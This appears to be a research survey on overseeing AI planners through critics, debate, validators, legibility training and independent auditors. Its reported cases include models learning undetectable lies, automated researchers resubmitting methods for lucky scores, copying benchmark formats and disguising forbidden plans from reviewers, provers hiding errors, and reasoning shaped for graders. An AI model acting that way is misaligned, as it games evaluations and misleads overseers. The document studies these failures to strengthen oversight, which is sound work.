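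With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a large *β* pushed the deception rate towards zero. When *β* was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At very low values, the answers also degenerated into a template that opened with a note of caution and a vague reference to "initial reports". With a detector that caught about 91%, *β* mattered much less, and in off-policy training it made no significant difference.

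A standard result about this objective helps explain why. If training reached the best possible trade-off, it would multiply the original odds of one answer over another by *e* to the power of (difference in reward ÷ *β*). Suppose the original model gives a particular undetectable lie once for every 10,000 times it gives the truthful answer, and its reward for the lie is higher by 1. At *β* = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the new model gives the lie about twice as often as the truth. At *β* = 0.2, the factor is about 148, and the lie remains rare, at about 1.5% as often as the truth. Actual training doesn't reach this optimum, but a small change in *β* can make a large difference to behaviour that starts out rare.

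The penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. When Goel and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter proposer without it, the plans satisfied 29.7% of rubric items, compared with 23.3% with the penalty. They read some of the plans, saw no obvious exploitation of the critic, and found more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. In the hospital example, a plan with a proper restore test may differ more from what the original model would have written than a plan that conceals the fault with one vaguer sentence. A strong penalty would then favour concealment. The penalty protected honesty in Cundy and Gleave's experiment because the original model was already mostly honest.

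### Why one model improved and the other learned to lie

Exploration and the KL penalty don't explain the difference between the two studies. Goel and colleagues used the same type of on-policy RL that produced the lying models, and did so without a KL penalty, which is risky by Cundy and Gleave's recommendations.

The two studies differed more in their rewards. In the lie-detector study, an undetected lie earned twice as much as the truth, so training favored lying once a model could evade the detector. In the rubric study, a flawed plan could at best earn as much as a sound one, because the critic didn't reward the flaw itself. The exception was where the critic mistook needless detail for quality, and there the plans did get worse.

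Christiano's coach is an intermediate case because it receives no bonus for a hidden fault but can still save work by concealing one. In the earlier example, concealment was worthwhile when the chance of discovery was below 20%. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the threshold for lying was one third. Both approaches leave an incentive to deceive that only an accurate critic can remove.

The models also had different opportunities to earn more reward honestly. In the lie-detector study, a truthful answer earned 1 regardless of its quality. The research planners had much more room to improve, since strict judges found that their plans met only a minority of the rubric items before training. Ordinary repairs can greatly improve the score of a plan that omits half the requirements. As those repairs run out, more of any further gain may have to come from the critic's mistakes. That would fit the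 divergence after step 120, although Goel and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also stopped training once a stronger judge disagreed with the critic, whereas Cundy and Gleave wanted to see what the training pressure would eventually produce.

Part of the difference may come from what each study could measure. Cundy and Gleave knew the facts behind every question, so they could count the lies. They used a model to classify the answers, but it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Goel and colleagues could count only the faults that experts or other models noticed. If training had also taught their model to hide faults from both the experts and the other models, their results would look much the same.

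The rubric study is therefore good evidence that training against an imperfect critic can improve plans in ways that experts recognize. But coaching makes approval more trustworthy only if the plans that gain approval through training are sound more often than those the critic already approved, and the study can't show whether they are.

### AI researchers and the tests they could not see

A developer can avoid some of this uncertainty by judging the proposer's work on tests that did not affect its reward. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* with AI systems that propose ways to train other models. Each system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix one undesirable behaviour in a small model, such as agreeing with whatever a user believes or stating something false despite having the correct information.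 For up to 48 hours, the system repeatedly wrote up a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received scores and tried again.

These proposers knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that determined their score, and how the untrained model had done on each, but they never saw the test questions. The score was the geometric mean of the progress on each benchmark. A method that closed 60% of the gap to a perfect result on two of three benchmarks, but made no progress on the third, scored 0. An ordinary average would have given it 40%. Using the geometric mean discourages a proposer from exploiting whichever benchmark is easiest to improve on.

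Chen and colleagues kept an extra benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the proposers. The method that led the scoreboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer a neutral test of the chosen method. For a neutral test, they used Petri, a tool in which a model acts out difficult conversations and looks for bad behaviour. They did not use Petri's results to select anything in this experiment. In Petri's tests, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

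The proposers earned their scores on benchmarks they knew by name, but they also did well on others they knew nothing about. Success on the unfamiliar benchmarks is better evidence of real improvement than a rising score on the original ones. It seems to depend on having several original benchmarks, because methods that a proposer had developed against only one did not generalize.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version. This is weaker evidence than the main result because Petri was the optimization target this time.

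The study also had a critic. Before each run, one monitor checked the proposer's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data, and another checked that the written description matched the code. After the runs, Chen and colleagues searched the records, including the proposers' reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26, the proposer resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data to resemble a benchmark's format, and in 8, it worded its description of a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. Some cases fit more than one category.

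In the 8 cases, proposers deliberately concealed something from a critic, though nobody had trained them to deceive it. None of those attempts reached the top three on a scoreboard, nor did any that copied a benchmark's format, but one lucky resubmission did. The true number of cases may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 was both proposer and checker and could have missed tricks that it doesn't recognize as tricks. Chen and colleagues add that their proposers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on its score might tamper with the evaluation itself.

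Hidden tests work here because researchers already know how to measure these ten behaviours. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise, and that AI systems could produce convincing work on them with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. The employer Christiano describes, who has commissioned an AI, is in that position, and a hidden benchmark would help only if somebody already knew what to test for.

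## Strengthening the critic and asking for plans that are easier to check

An employer without a hidden benchmark can still try to make repair more rewarding for the coach than concealment. In the earlier example, concealment was more rewarding when the critic had less than a 20% chance of exposing it. A better critic raises that chance, and so do plans that are easy to check. Such plans also lower the cost of repair if the tests are ready to use. Suppose the hospital kept a spare machine for restore tests, and this halved the cost of the repair from 0.3 to 0.15. The threshold would fall to 5%, so the example's 15% chance of exposure would be enough for the coach to have the proposer test the backup.

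Researchers have tried adding rounds of argument, training the critic along with the proposer, and training proposers to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Each of these experiments changes how much a proposer gains from a hidden fault, though none has a separate coach.

### Adding rounds of argument

In 2026 a team at the research organization Arcadia Alignment measured how much each round of argument contributes. They used 28 questions with known answers: programming problems, grid puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proof checker accepts only valid proofs. The proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could solve each question only some of the time.

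For each question, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model judged whether each solution was right by answering "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" became the solution's score.

The team then applied best-of-N on paper. If someone draws *n* solutions with replacement from a pool of *N* and keeps the highest-scoring one, the solution ranked *r*-th from the bottom is chosen with probability

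(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

The top-ranked solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. The team used the same formula with the ranking reversed to favor the critiques that lower the score most. This let them increase the selection pressure on the proposer and the critic separately and measure how often the selected solution was correct.

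Selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Adding a critic countered this fall. A round of rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Debate also beat giving the proposer a similar number of extra thinking tokens in the two domains where rebuttals helped, but the extra thinking was more useful than debate for the Lean proofs.

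The rebuttal instructions may explain part of the harm. The proposer wasn't allowed to admit an error or change its solution, so if its proof was broken, it could only insist that the proof worked, and the judge couldn't run the proof checker to find out. Christiano would let the proposer change its idea in response to criticism. The study doesn't test that, so it measures how well argument exposes faults but not whether it leads to repairs.

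Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy overall. This is weaker evidence against a stronger critic than it seems, because the uncertainty was large enough to hide a modest benefit and the team had already averaged the judge's score over many critiques from the "unoptimized" critic. According to a follow-up comment on the study, this averaging had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique mattered little except on programming problems with rebuttals. An approver might therefore learn more from ten people's typical objections to the hospital's plan than from the most alarming one, although ten people can share a blind spot.

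The published critiques also show how a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. One problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the single sample answer. Both critiques tested it on a star with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated the true value as 6 and concluded that the formula happened to be right in that case. The judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critique calculated 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's score dropped to 0.

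The true value is 5. The first move reaches one end. Each try after that takes two moves and reaches the other end half the time, so the tries add four moves on average. The stronger critique correctly claimed that the formula is wrong, but its arithmetic was also wrong, and the judge didn't notice. The same mistake could have caused a correct solution to be rejected.

The team notes several limits to these results. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, so it can't reveal a trick that a model would learn on one question and use on all the others. The judge gave one-word verdicts, although letting it reason first changed little on the programming problems. The debaters had no private space to think, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real fault, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. In some cases, accuracy with a critic was also beginning to level off or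 fall as selection got stronger, so even stronger selection might bring the overoptimization back.

### People reading critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether layers of criticism help human judges. Some of their 32 participants answered multiple-choice questions, others critiqued two of these answers and gave their own, and a third group compared two such critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83% for the critiques and 91% for the comparisons. Some of that gain comes from the extra effort, since a majority vote among five people who answered independently reached 82%.

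Extra levels of criticism stopped helping sooner when AI models wrote the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, participants were right 44% of the time alone, 69% after reading answers from a 72-billion-parameter model, and 70% after also reading its critiques. Another level of criticism reduced this to 66%. With a smaller model, the extra level lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points in mathematics and 3 in English. Differences of this size could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that an approver can always improve its judgment by adding another layer. These results also come from models that nobody had rewarded for misleading their readers.

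*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested deliberate deception by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When Sonnet also knew that its opponent was smaller and was instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the number rose to 18. These results are encouraging for a critic that is weaker than the coach. But instructions are a mild form of pressure, and a proposer trained against the same critic would have many thousands of attempts to learn what it accepts.

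### A critic that learns, and a validator that checks it

The judge in Arcadia's example accepted the critic's arithmetic without checking it. *RLAC* (2025) adds an outside validator that checks whether the critic's objection is true. The critic names one specific thing that is probably wrong with the proposer's output. If the validator confirms the fault, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the proposer gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models train on the results, so the critic keeps looking for faults in the proposer's current work.

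In principle, a critic needs to raise only one objection at a time. If an output counts as correct only when it passes every possible check, and each check returns 1 or 0, then the product of the results shows whether the output is correct. That product equals the lowest result, so a critic that always finds the check with the lowest result makes the others unnecessary. This saves a great deal of work if the critic is good at picking checks, but a critic that picks badly can make a flawed output seem correct.

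The main experiment trained models to write short biographies. The validator was FactScore, which checks individual claims against Wikipedia. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter proposer writing eight sentences about people it had not trained on.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct (FactScore) | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
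| A fixed reward model scores each biography | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| The validator checks every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| The critic picks the facts to check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic reduced the number of checks by a factor of 5.7 and produced slightly better scores than checking everything. The biographies produced with the critic contained fewer wrong facts but also slightly fewer correct ones. FactScore was both the validator and the final measure, so the experiment wouldn't reveal whether the proposer had learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes.

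In programming, the critic proposed test cases. Training with the critic raised the average benchmark score from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran a full set of tests. These are small gains, but training with the critic took 192,000 test runs instead of about 7.86 million and used a much smaller set of problems.

In one of two further experiments with a 4-billion-parameter proposer, the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. The proposer's FactScore fell from its starting value of 0.619 to 0.607, so an adapting critic does nothing useful if nobody checks its claims.

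When they kept the validator but froze the critic, the score rose to 0.825, marginally above the 0.817 with a critic that kept learning. But the proposer achieved this partly by saying less, stating 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training. With the learning critic, it stated 21.6. The frozen critic was also no longer much use, since only about 19% of the facts it objected to were wrong, compared with about 18% of all the facts in the finished biographies. If those figures are comparable, the critic did hardly better than picking facts at random. Even late in training, about 40% of the facts the learning critic objected to were wrong.

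A proposer that leaves things out is a particular worry when it writes plans. Removing a doubtful date from a biography makes it a little less informative but no less true. If the hospital's proposer deletes the sentence about the backup, the hospital still has no working backup, but the critic has one fewer claim to attack.

### What could serve as the validator for a plan

A validator for a plan has to settle one narrow claim before the employer acts on the plan. The hospital could settle some objections much more easily than others:

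| The critic's objection | A possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has restored the backup | Restore it on a spare machine and compare it with the live records | Whether staff could do this under pressure |
| A weekend is too short | Time a trial copy of part of the records | Delays that appear only at full scale |
| Staff won't know when to abandon the switch | Ask the night managers to decide several written cases and compare their answers | What they would do when tired and short of information |
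| The new system will make care worse | None before the switch | Nearly everything |

When no such check exists, another model can serve as the validator, but this partly brings back the original problem because the proposer can learn what that model wrongly accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small model checked the answers to mathematics problems during training. After about 450 training steps, its rewards diverged from a stronger model's verdicts because the model in training had learned to get meaningless answers accepted. The rewards from a simpler, rule-based checker stayed consistent with the stronger model's verdicts throughout.

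The number of checks required is another obstacle. The critic in *RLAC* needed tens of thousands even after all the reductions, and a hospital can run perhaps a dozen restore tests. Developers could train the critic where many checks are feasible, such as in software, and hope that its skill at finding weak points carries over to plans, but *RLAC* tested its critics only on the kind of work they trained on.

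A validator protects the proposer from false objections, and it stops the critic from being rewarded for frightening the approver, which was one of Christiano's concerns. But it also can't catch faults the critic never mentions. If the critic never raises the possibility that the two databases treat simultaneous edits differently, the validator won't check for it. The critic can learn to look for this kind of fault only if it occasionally raises one and has it confirmed.

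### Oversight leagues

The frozen critic's decline supports Bricman's assumption that a capable enough agent can get around any fixed evaluator that scores it. On that assumption, the evaluator would have to improve at least as fast as the agent, so in *Hypothesis Subspace*, a series of posts from around 2022, he suggested "oversight leagues", in which the two train against each other.

The name refers to AlphaStar, which learned to play StarCraft by competing against a league of opponents. Each side would train against current and past versions of the other, so that the evaluator can still catch old tricks. The evaluator would also get help that the agent doesn't. It could practise against simulated future versions of the agent, and developers could search for the inputs it rates most highly, however absurd, and train it to reject them.

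Unlike StarCraft, an oversight league has no rules that decide who has won. The evaluator begins with a fixed set of examples of what people want, then learns mainly by treating what the agent produces as examples of what they don't want. Many standards fit the original examples. Competition should lead to one that is hard to game, but nothing ensures that it is the one people had in mind.

For example, a hospital might start its critic with 20 good migration plans that all include a restore test and schedule the switch for a weekend. After long training, the critic might reliably enforce the weekend but accept any restore test that resembles those in the examples. Sound plans that differ from the originals could also be added to the examples to reject. Bricman acknowledges that the pressure may not be enough to make the evaluator reflect human preferences accurately. The validator in *RLAC*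 addresses this problem by supplying new facts throughout training, which is possible only where somebody can establish the facts.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Besides improving the critic, developers can train the proposer to produce work that a limited critic can judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They call a solution "legible" if a reader can tell whether it is right.

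The experiment began with a model rewarded only for getting the right answer, so nothing in its training encouraged it to keep its solutions understandable. Its accuracy was high, but its solutions grew long and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earns one for incorrect solutions that do. Each round starts by training a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier in both roles. The sneaky role gives the verifier practice at finding hidden faults, and the helpful role has to find ways of writing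 that a sneaky prover can't easily imitate.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. At the end, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. People caught fewer of them, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

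Some details of the training matter for anyone who wants to coach a proposer this way:

- The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not hopelessly so. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.
- A reward that put correctness strictly ahead of persuasiveness worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without looking for the error.
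- When the prover earned its reward from the verifier's score alone, the verifier still became somewhat more robust, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This comparison also comes from a flawed pilot.

The method needed known answers to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones during training. Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less relevant where ground truth is too hard or expensive to collect, as it is for most plans. They hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them, but they trained on a single set of problems and did not test this.

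### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, by about 60% to 80%. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader.

Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for accuracy and then froze it. A translator rewrote the solver's solutions in one of two roles: a faithful role that had to keep the solver's answer, or a sneaky role that argued for a wrong one. The faithful translator lost reward for being especially convincing when the solver's answer was wrong, so this method also needs known answers.

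| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The comparison with the original game probably exaggerates the translator's advantage. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't let the ordinary prover reason before writing its proof, which they think could be another main cause of its low score. They also didn't ask people to judge the rewritten solutions, and reported only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

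The arrangement appeals to a coach because the proposer can plan in whatever way works best and explain the result afterwards. The explanation may then have little to do with how the proposer arrived at the plan. This hardly matters for a sum, since the reader can check the new proof, but a plan's safety may depend on something the proposer considered and the translator left out.

### Coaching a plan so that others can check it

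To make a plan easier to check, the coach would have the proposer split it into the claims that must hold for it to work. For each claim, the proposer would state a test, the result that would count as failure, and what happens to the plan in that case. It would commit to all this before anyone runs a test. The critic could then focus on missing claims and weak tests instead of the prose. Someone other than the proposer would run the tests.

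The commitment matters most after a rejection, when the proposer has a reason to pick a test that it expects to pass. The hospital's faulty backup would pass a test of whether it opens without errors, even with the scanned documents missing. A stricter test would compare the restored records of randomly chosen patients, including scans, with the live ones. If the scans are missing for 5% of patients, a sample of 60 will include at least one such patient about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60), so a useful test can be small.

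A proposer that is already good at supplying tests may be less likely to learn to bluff. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward that models receive for making a claim, even when the claim is false and they provide no proof. Models that were better at producing proofs bluffed less. Using a coach to make a proposer better at honest work could therefore be effective, since it makes plans easier for the proposer to repair without requiring anyone to catch more concealments.

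Splitting a plan into claims creates other problems. Each claim can look safe while the plan as a whole doesn't. If 40 independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 13%. A long list can also hide an error that neither the proposer nor the critic can locate, as in the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. The tests also cover only what the proposer thought to claim. If no claim mentions simultaneous edits, the plan can pass every test and still lose prescriptions on Sunday night.

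### Whether a clearer plan is a sounder one

A plan can become clearer without becoming better. Kim and Lee's translator, for example, changed how solutions read without changing their accuracy. The word "legible" makes it easier to confuse the two, because Kirchner and colleagues use it to describe a solution whose errors a reader would spot, while in ordinary use it means only that the text is easy to follow.

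At the hospital, a technician might submit a rambling plan with the results of a full restore test on page nine. A coached proposer might submit two clean pages that give an owner and a time for every step and confirm that the backup opens without errors. A busy approver would probably prefer the coached proposer's plan, even though the technician's is sounder.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 such plans are sound. The table shows what a critic might approve under different assumptions about the writing.

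| The plans are | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Sound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to follow | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| Pleasant to read but no easier to check | 48 | 40 | 55% |
| Easy to check | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Easy to check, with only 40 of the 100 sound because of the tax | 36 | 12 | 75% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. Good prose alone can make approval less trustworthy, because it can persuade the critic whether or not the plan is sound. Approval becomes more trustworthy when plans are easy to check, even if the plans themselves are no better. With a legibility tax, the hospital has fewer good plans to choose from but can still trust the approved ones more.

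The plans themselves improve only if somebody runs the tests and the proposer acts on the results.

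## Separating the coach from the auditor

Someone also has to choose those tests and judge the results, and the coach is badly placed to do it. At the hospital, the coach has read the draft, had the technicians restore the backup and agreed to the new schedule. If the hospital asks it to certify the plan, it will probably go over the same points. It never considered that the two databases might treat simultaneous edits differently, so the plan includes no test for that, and the request to certify gives it no new reason to think of one. The coach's reputation is also at stake, because it should have caught any serious fault it reports now during the earlier review.

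*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that follows part of this reasoning. Among its more than 50 AI agents, those that write code can't declare their own work finished. Separate critics check the work against criteria fixed in advance and can veto it. According to the company's own figures, the system catches over 90% of errors before a user sees them, at an extra cost of 38.6%. A veto sends the work back for another attempt, and the coding agents can keep revising until the critics approve, so the critics are not auditors.

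### Why the training records are not enough

A developer can't, in general, replace an auditor by studying the training records, even though these show every answer the proposer gave and every verdict it received. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker decides the reward. The checker they study accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones.

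The proof compares two worlds with the same checker, starting model and random choices. Every answer the checker accepts is right in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The model's first answer and the checker's verdict are the same in both worlds, so training changes the model in the same way, and the same holds at every later step. The two records are therefore identical, and any method that relies on the record alone must reach the same conclusion in both worlds. If it raises the alarm in the second world, it raises a false alarm just as often in the first.

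Suppose the hospital's critic has approved 500 migration plans that each mention a backup, but has never checked whether anyone had restored the backup. Its records would look the same whether all 500 backups worked or none did.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help much, because for any particular answer, the record is consistent with a world in which the reader's judgment of it is wrong at least half the time. The developer also can't use the record to correct the training in a way that is guaranteed to make accepted errors rarer without also making right answers rarer. A correction that works in one world can do the reverse in another where the right and wrong answers are swapped. The penalty for drifting from the original model has the same limitation, since it depends only on the model and the verdicts.

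These results rule out methods that work whatever the truth is, but reading the records may still help someone who knows the subject. A database engineer who read the 500 plans would probably become worried quite soon, because they would already know, from outside the records, that unrestored backups often fail.

Approval can rise while accuracy falls, as it did with some of Arunkumar and colleagues' faulty checkers. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, this depended on how many accepted answers were wrong at the start. When half were wrong, accuracy fell throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept rising along with the reward. This suggests that a small audit before training starts could be very useful.

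They also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace a string of digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were right. When audits determined whether accepted answers were right and a correction fed the results back into training, the model was right 97.2% of the time. When only a random quarter of the accepted answers were audited, it was still right 95.2% of the time.

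The contrast is striking, even though the setup made errors easy to learn because the model had practised them beforehand. Unlike an auditor's findings, the findings of these audits are used to train the model. That is safe if the audits are always right, as they were here. But if an auditor has blind spots, training the proposer on its findings makes it a second critic, and someone else has to check what the proposer has learned from it.

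### What to keep apart

A separate name and a separate office don't make an auditor independent. There are at least five things that it and the coach should not share:

| Shared by coach and auditor | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward | The auditor loses by reporting a fault that the coach missed |
| Information | The auditor takes over the coach's assumptions, or the coach prepares the plan for the auditor's tests |
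| Model lineage (developer, base model, training data) | The auditor overlooks the same kinds of fault as the coach |
| Timing | An auditor that comments on drafts later has to judge its own advice |
| Who hears the findings | The proposer learns to pass the audit, or the coach explains a fault away before the approver hears of it |

Even an auditor with no stake in the coach's success can have a bad incentive. If it earns a bonus for each fault it reports, it will report doubtful ones, as Christiano's critic does. The approver could instead plant known faults in a few plans and reward the auditor for finding them and for reporting no faults in sound plans. This would also show roughly how much the auditor misses, at least for the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

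Accountants have long faced this problem. Section 201 of the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm that audits a listed company from also selling it bookkeeping, financial information systems, valuations and several other services. The evidence that such work had impaired audits is mixed. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought relatively more other services from their auditors. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no significant link between companies later having to correct their accounts and the fees they paid their auditors for information systems or internal audit work, both of which the law had banned. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors had fewer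 corrections. An adviser who knows a company well may be better at auditing it, so separating the two roles may make audits worse in that respect.

The same tension applies to information about plans. An auditor needs to know a lot about the hospital's systems, and Christiano wanted even the critic to know everything the proposer knows. The order in which the auditor learns things may matter more than how much it learns, so it can inspect the databases and write down what could go wrong before reading the coach's explanation of why the plan is safe. The reviewer in *ARIS* reads the files itself for a similar reason.

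AI developers face a version of this problem with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), this reasoning may contain things that training penalizes in the model's outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. That makes it useful to an auditor, but only if the graders that set the rewards don't read it. If they do, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks good to them.

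OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally scored the chain of thought during some of the RL training of its recent models. The company investigated and presented evidence that its models' reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review is an outside opinion on the company's evidence and drew on conversations with OpenAI staff, so it falls short of an independent audit. The accident suggests that if there is a rule about what graders may see, somebody also has to check that the training code follows it.

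### Different models, similar mistakes

An employer who uses a coach from one developer and an auditor from another gets less independence between them than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for shared developers and, where known, shared architecture. When one model judged others by comparing their answers with its own, it overrated the less accurate ones, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

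Panels of judges have the same weakness. If *m* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their average verdict is about as informative as that of

*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, or contradicts it. The correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and on some items people disagreed a lot, so a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

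*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar test in which newer models had to pick the better of two responses. The table shows results for 400 pairs. The cross-developer panel consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and the small models have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
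|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, different developers | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different developers as between those from the same developer, but the correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. These estimates are rough because each leading model made few errors. The reference answer may also have been wrong in some of the cases where all three disagreed with it.

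Forecasting is closer to auditing plans. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

Suppose a coach and an auditor each miss 20% of serious faults. If their misses were independent, the auditor would also miss 20% of the faults that got past the coach. With a correlation of 0.56, it would miss 65% of them. A much weaker auditor that misses 40% of all serious faults, but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.07 with the coach's, would miss 47% of them, so the employer would be better off with the weaker auditor. Nobody has measured these correlations for faults in plans, and coaching may well raise them, since it removes the faults that the coach can see. Even so, an auditor's own accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the coach's misses it will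 catch.

The mixed panel in the table shows why this shouldn't be taken too far. It was equivalent to more independent judges than the three leading models were, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate because the small models were often wrong. On a second set of 300 pairs, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share before deciding how to combine their votes.

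### How quickly an audit wears out

An auditor that starts out independent can lose its independence through its verdicts, even if it doesn't explain them. The proposer learns a little about the tests from each verdict and can choose its next plan accordingly.

Suppose an AI system plans record migrations for many hospitals, and the auditor tests the plans on *n* = 1,000 secret simulated hospitals. The auditor drew these at random from the kinds of hospital the system will serve. For each version of the system, the auditor reports only whether enough of the plans worked. The employer wants to know how far the success rate on these 1,000 cases could be from the success rate across all hospitals of those kinds.

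For a version that its developers fixed before hearing any verdict, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality answers this. The chance that the two rates differ by more than *ε* is at most

2*e*^(−2*nε*²).

If the employer accepts a chance *δ* of being misled, setting this expression equal to *δ* gives a margin of *ε* = √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*)). With *δ* = 0.05, the margin is about 4 percentage points.

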